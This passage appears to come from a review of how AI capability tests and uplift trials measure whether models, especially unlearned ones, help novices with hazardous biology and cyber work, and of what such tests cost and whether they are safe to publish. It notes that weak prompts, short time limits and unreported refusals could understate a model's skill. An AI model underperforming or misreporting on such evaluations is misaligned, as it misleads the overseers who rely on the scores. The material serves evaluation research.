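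Many people would first blame a lack of hands-on skill. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognise them under a microscope and keep them free of contamination. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading about it.

The results across tasks do not fit this explanation well. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and judgement by eye, yet more than half of the search-only group succeeded at it, and it was the task where models most clearly helped. Molecular cloning also involves bench work, but participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list of sequences. A language model should be able to help with that part, but cloning was the only task on which people with models did slightly worse.

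The transcripts contain a better explanation for the cloning result. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but arrived at a correct request at about the same rate. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reply to the trial, describes an analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

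The trial team had chosen the models partly because they did well on VCT, ProtocolQA and a benchmark of cloning problems. Those scores did not predict how well the models would help a beginner with an actual cloning task.

The beginners' own questions may be part of the reason. Experts write benchmark questions and include the relevant details in the correct terms. A beginner who doesn't know which details matter may leave them out, and may not notice when the reply is wrong. In the computer-based study, participants who had models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. In the laboratory, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe.

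It is less clear that better use of the models would have changed the outcome. People who used them more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the interval for that comparison includes a fairly large benefit. People who struggled may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking.

### Newer models

Current models might do better. In Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. Since cloning stopped most participants in the Active Site trial, better advice at that stage could considerably increase how many complete the whole sequence. But we would need to test the advice with novices to know whether it does.

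No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices models from 2026. In Active Site's trial, participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies, including the work in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, had ten or fewer participants, covered only a short period, or both. They also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. A real attempt would be harder because it would include setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, which the trial left out, but newer models and specialised tools could make it easier.

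### From a lower score to less help

Every model in these studies had its knowledge intact, so the studies provide evidence about whether a high score predicts practical help, but not about whether unlearning removes that help. The laboratory result suggests that high scores can overstate how useful a model is to a novice. That does not undermine Li and colleagues' claim that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help.

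To estimate from a drop in test score how much less a model helps people, researchers would need to know how help varies across a range of scores. Suppose a model scores 45% on a troubleshooting test and raises people's completion rate on a task from 55% to 69%. After unlearning, it scores 5%. If help rises in proportion to the score, nearly all of the 14-point benefit has gone. If the benefit came from general advice that the test doesn't cover, most of it remains. If people need several correct answers in a row, the benefit may have disappeared long before the score reached 5%.

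Active Site's trial cannot distinguish these possibilities. Participants moved freely between models from three companies, so the trial produced one result for all of them together, which cannot show how a model's help changes with its score. Comparing ordinary models of different strengths would be a start, but the relationship between scores and help might not be the same for unlearned models, which are supposed to keep their general reasoning.

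Some of the evidence suggests that much of a model's help could survive unlearning. In the laboratory study, participants obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture, the task with the clearest benefit. Cell culture is a standard technique throughout biology, so a developer would want unlearning to preserve knowledge of it. In the computer-based study, participants most often rated explanations of concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful kind of help. A model that had lost its hazardous knowledge could probably still explain ordinary biology and search the web.

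However, Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the written responses suggests that the higher scores may be due more to correcting major errors than to explanations, even though only 12% chose error detection. Spotting an error in specialised work may well depend on the kind of knowledge that unlearning removes.

An unlearned model could even leave a beginner worse off than no model, because RMU models often invent answers and trusting an invented instruction could waste days in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers may stop a determined user more effectively than refusals, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere. They did not test this by giving some participants misleading models.

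### The missing trial arm

Measuring the effect of unlearning would take a third group in a trial like Active Site's. One group would use the original model, another the same model after unlearning, and the last would have search alone. Both groups with models would also have search, as they would in real life. Everyone would have the same training, time and equipment. Researchers could then calculate the share of the model's help that survived:

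(success rate with unlearned model − success rate with search) / (success rate with original model − success rate with search).

With Active Site's cell-culture results, for example, the original model's benefit would be 69% − 55% = 14 points. If 60% of the unlearned group succeeded, the unlearned model would have kept 5 of those 14 points, or about a third of the benefit. This calculation would not work for the core sequence, because the group with the original models did slightly worse than the search-only group. A trial cannot show that unlearning removed a benefit if it did not detect one with the original model, which is the same problem as a floor effect in an agentic test.

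Participants in the two groups with models would not need to know which version they had, though hiding this would work only if the unlearned model still wrote fluently. Active Site, by contrast, could not hide from participants whether they had a model, so their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

For safety, participants would have to work on a harmless procedure, but a model that had lost only hazardous virology might rightly keep its knowledge of that procedure. The researchers would therefore have to make the model unlearn the harmless procedure itself, putting documents about it in the forget set and documents about related laboratory work in the retain set. They would also need to test participants on a second harmless procedure that the model was meant to keep. If people did worse on both, the method had probably damaged the model in general. Success would show that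 the method can remove a model's ability to give practical help, though it might still fail on a hazardous subject with different training documents.

The trial would need large groups. If unlearning removed the whole 14-point benefit in cell culture, the trial would need about 215 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. If it removed half the benefit, the trial would need about 840 per group, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. To show that the help had gone, the researchers would have to set a limit in advance, such as a success rate no more than ten points above the search-only rate, and show that the result fell within it. That would take about 420 people per group. Failing to find a difference between the group using the unlearned model and the search-only group would not be enough. Recording the furthest step each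 person reached, instead of only success or failure, would reduce the numbers needed.

Cybersecurity may be an easier place to start, because participants need no laboratory and software can check many of the results. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A similar trial could include several versions of a downloadable model with different amounts of unlearning, each tested beforehand on multiple-choice questions and agentic tasks. The results would show whether people got less help from the versions with lower scores, and which kind of test better predicted the reduction in help.

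## What do these tests cost, and what is safe to publish?

A trial with a separate group of people for each version of a model would give the most direct evidence about unlearning, but few researchers could afford one. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call uplift trials the gold standard for measuring how much a model helps scientists. AISI has run several, but the paper describes them as slow, expensive and hard to repeat for every new model. Automated questions, by contrast, take experts only a short burst of effort to write, and anyone can then run them cheaply.

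AISI designed its long-form tasks as a compromise. In each task, a model writes step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. An expert would need several hours to write them well. A second model grades the instructions against a marking scheme written by experts.

### Building a test and running it

The published figures are patchy, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Test | Cost to build | Cost to run once |
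|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Over $200,000 | Very little, since the model writes nothing |
| AISI's long-form tasks | Experts write and repeatedly revise a marking scheme for each task (amount not stated) | Ten automatic gradings per answer, plus two experts checking five answers per task (amount not stated) |
| CyberGym | Mostly automated (amount not stated) | About $3,000 in model fees, without extended reasoning |
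| ABC-Bench | 175 expert hours for the human baseline, at $200 per finished task (cost of writing the tasks not stated) | Model fees (amount not stated), with software doing the scoring |
| Active Site's trial | Laboratory, materials and staff (amount not stated) | 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions, or at most 23,868 scheduled hours (pay not stated) |

WMDP cost $200,000, or about $48 for each of its original 4,157 questions. That one-off expense could benefit the hundreds of researchers who might use the test. Most of CyberGym's expense comes from running it. Google's automated testing service had already been finding software faults for years and storing an input that triggers each one. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the descriptions and reject unclear cases, so they needed people mainly to check samples. But every full run costs about $2 per task, and the whole study used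 more than $40,000 in fees and 1,000 hours on specialised processors.

Wang and colleagues kept extended reasoning off in their main comparison to save money. High reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5's success rate, so a tight budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. They also offer a random subset of 300 tasks, which should cost about $600 per run at the same rate.

ABC-Bench's human baseline was fairly cheap. Liu and colleagues scored 34 submissions, which cost $6,800 at $200 each. The rate was about $39 an hour. They do not have to repeat the baseline for each new model. However, they suspect that differences in motivation help explain why the experts' scores varied so much, and higher pay might have changed the result.

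Hong and colleagues report that participants in Active Site's trial attended an average of 37 sessions, which is about 22,600 hours of work in total. They received hourly pay and a completion bonus. At an assumed $20 an hour, the wages alone would be about $450,000. The trial compared one group of models with ordinary search, so testing another model would mean paying another group of participants.

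Nobody seems to have published a price for expert grading. If two specialists each spent half an hour on every one of 100 long answers, their 100 hours would cost about $3,900 at ABC-Bench's rate, slightly more than a full run of CyberGym. AISI reduces this expense by having experts check only a sample. AISI's *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* describes an even cheaper format, with answers of 100 to 400 words and mostly automatic grading.

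Expert checks on AISI's long-form tasks show why leaving experts out is risky. In one task, models explained how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. The experts lowered the grades of more than 70% of the answers they checked, mostly because the automatic grader had accepted plans that did not name a required component.

The experts in AISI's sample check only answers that the automatic grader marked as workable, so they can find grades that are too high but not answers that it wrongly failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader will fail a valid approach if the marking scheme leaves it out. After successful unlearning, nearly all answers should fail, and a workable plan among them would mean that the skill had survived. Experts would therefore need to check the failures as well.

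Writing good tests is also expensive. Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records the funder's two-year grant of $2,946,250 to FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench. The grant was for creating biology benchmarks in general, not a single test. Specialists wrote every task and marking scheme for *LifeSciBench*, and others reviewed them in several rounds, which suggests a similar kind of expense.

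### Why unlearning research needs cheap tests

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to test only a few versions of it. $3,000 in fees or a few weeks of specialists' time is minor compared with the cost of training a leading model. Even laboratory trials may be affordable if they are infrequent. Ho and Berg suggest running them at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every release.

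Unlearning researchers have to test many more versions, because each method has settings to tune. Suppose a team compares twelve methods, as Fan and colleagues did, and tries three learning rates and three retain weights for each on two models. That makes 12 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 versions. At the rates above, running all of CyberGym on each version would cost $648,000 in total, and running the 300-task subset would cost about $130,000. An uplift trial would need 215 people per version to detect the loss of all the help Active Site saw in cell culture, or more than 46,000 participants for all 216 versions.

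The CyberGym estimate is probably too high for small models, which researchers can run on their own machines, but WMDP would still be far cheaper. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes shared software for comparing methods across benchmarks, built partly because researchers had not tried new methods on every existing benchmark. Comparisons on that scale are practical only when software can run and score the tests.

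A team could tune its methods on WMDP and then run a more expensive test on only the best five versions. Five full runs of CyberGym would cost about $15,000. But choosing versions by their WMDP scores could mean choosing the wrong ones. The team would reject a version that had lost the practical skill but could still answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and it might keep one that still had the skill but no longer chose answer letters properly. Also testing a few versions chosen at random would help the team notice these mistakes.

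### What a test can give away

A more realistic test is more expensive and more dangerous to publish. WMDP divides knowledge into three levels of hazard, from general science at the lowest to how to build or use a weapon at the highest. Its questions cover the middle level.

Li and colleagues then screened the questions in several stages. The team immediately removed any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Most of these concerned biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. With help from outside lawyers, the team also assessed the test against US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as physical goods. The team withheld 122 biology questions and used them as a private check on the public test.

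This screening makes WMDP safer to publish but moves it further from what a developer wants to measure. The closer a test comes to a real procedure, the more it reveals when published. A multiple-choice question about yeast reveals one fact about baking, while a troubleshooting question about a flat loaf reveals a common failure and its cause. A marking scheme for a whole loaf lists everything the baker must get right, and an answer that earns full marks can be used as a recipe.

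AISI's marking schemes, which run from 0 to 10, illustrate the last step. Each score requires everything the lower scores require. A score of 10 means the plan would almost certainly work, so its criteria describe a complete procedure. The experts also try to list every valid approach, which would give a reader alternatives if one route was blocked. This is harmless for petunias, but a scheme for a dangerous virus would be nearly as hazardous as the protocol itself.

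A test with safe questions can still produce hazardous results. CyberGym uses faults that developers had repaired at least three months before Wang and colleagues included them. But the agents also found 34 previously unknown faults, some during the benchmark and the rest in a separate search of current software. The team reported these to the programs' maintainers and withheld the details until a repair was available or 90 days had passed.

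### Ways to make testing safer

Researchers can publish the most about tests that use harmless stand-in tasks. AISI, for example, could explain publicly how the petunia task worked and what the automatic grader got wrong. Active Site similarly used cells free of human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease in its laboratory tasks. However, researchers can be less certain that results from stand-in tasks apply to the real procedure. Hong and colleagues say that some of their tasks, especially molecular cloning, were simpler than the real work. In an unlearning study, researchers would also have to make the model forget the harmless task itself.

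Cybersecurity researchers can also test models on real software faults that have since been repaired. Knowledge of a repaired fault is much less useful to an attacker, although people who have not installed the repair are still exposed. Biology has no equivalent, because a method for making a dangerous virus still works years after it is published.

Keeping questions private lets a test cover more sensitive material. It also keeps the questions out of models' training data and stops researchers from tuning their methods to the test. But outsiders can't check a private set. O'Brien and colleagues could find WMDP's shortcut questions, and Easley and Farquhar could find its harmless ones, only because the test was public. The 122 withheld questions may have similar faults, but only people with access can check.

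Controlled access lets approved outsiders use a test that the public can't see. Major AI companies have run all three ABC-Bench tasks on their own models. Liu and colleagues' paper describes the tools and scoring for the most sensitive task, Screening Evasion, but leaves out the prompt. Controlled access seems sensible for companies about to release a model. It is less convenient for the university groups that develop many unlearning methods, because they would have to persuade the test's owner that they are trustworthy and that their project is worth the effort.

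A developer can also publish the scores without the marking scheme, as Anthropic did for the planning trial in its Claude Opus 4 card. This protects sensitive details, but readers cannot tell what a score means or compare models. Ho and Berg point out that outsiders could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's trial, even though the two companies' models were about equally capable.

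A government institute can solve part of this problem because its staff can give the same secret test to models from several companies. In May 2024, for example, AISI reported on five language models from major developers. But Ho and Berg found that outside testers ran tests less often than developers did, might not get the newest models before release, and in two cases did not name the models they had tested. AISI's more recent cybersecurity results do name the models. An institute also has limited staff, so a research group with dozens of unlearned models could hardly expect it to test them all.

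### The dispute over openness

Li and colleagues argue that tests should be open because private ones limit research into both measuring and reducing the danger. Their experience supports this, since later researchers could compare methods on the same questions and find faults in the questions. Liu and colleagues also want tests to be repeatable, and prefer checking results with software to relying on graders' judgement.

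The case for secrecy starts from the fact that a team can release a withheld marking scheme later but can't take back a published one. Li and colleagues accept this argument for the most dangerous material, and warn that a public set of highly sensitive questions would help attackers. Liu and colleagues judge that the benefits of publishing ABC-Bench outweigh the risks, partly because it tests abilities that are already documented, but they still withhold one prompt. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which material is too dangerous to publish.

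Keeping the questions in a virology test private protects less than it used to if anyone can download a model that answers half of them correctly. But the answer key is still more useful than the model's answers, because experts have checked it and someone who relies on the model does not know which half of its answers is wrong.

Ho and Berg doubt that information hazards explain all the secrecy. The reports they reviewed in mid-2025 often left out details that seemed safe to publish, such as how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could interpret many of those results because example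 questions were public, but for most of the other tests they had to trust the developer's account.

A developer benefits when its model scores low on these tests, because a model found to be dangerous may need safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. Ho and Berg therefore worry that developers could test or report too little, and suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust. Developers do not always act on this incentive. Anthropic, for example, decided to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

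A claim to have removed a skill makes the conflict of interest worse, because the developer then hopes for a low score. Weak prompts, short time limits and unreported refusals would lower an unlearned model's score without removing any skill. If the test is secret, outsiders can't see that this has happened. Developers could publish the number of attempts, the time limits, the refusals and the range of possible scores for both the original and the unlearned model without revealing any questions.

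Active Site's trial shows how much researchers can disclose even on a sensitive subject. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants started work, registered the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and published their code. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The board was not fully independent of the industry, because one member represented the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies that also helped to fund the trial. But the funders had no authority over the design, and outsiders can use the registered plans to check whether the team changed its methods after seeing the results.
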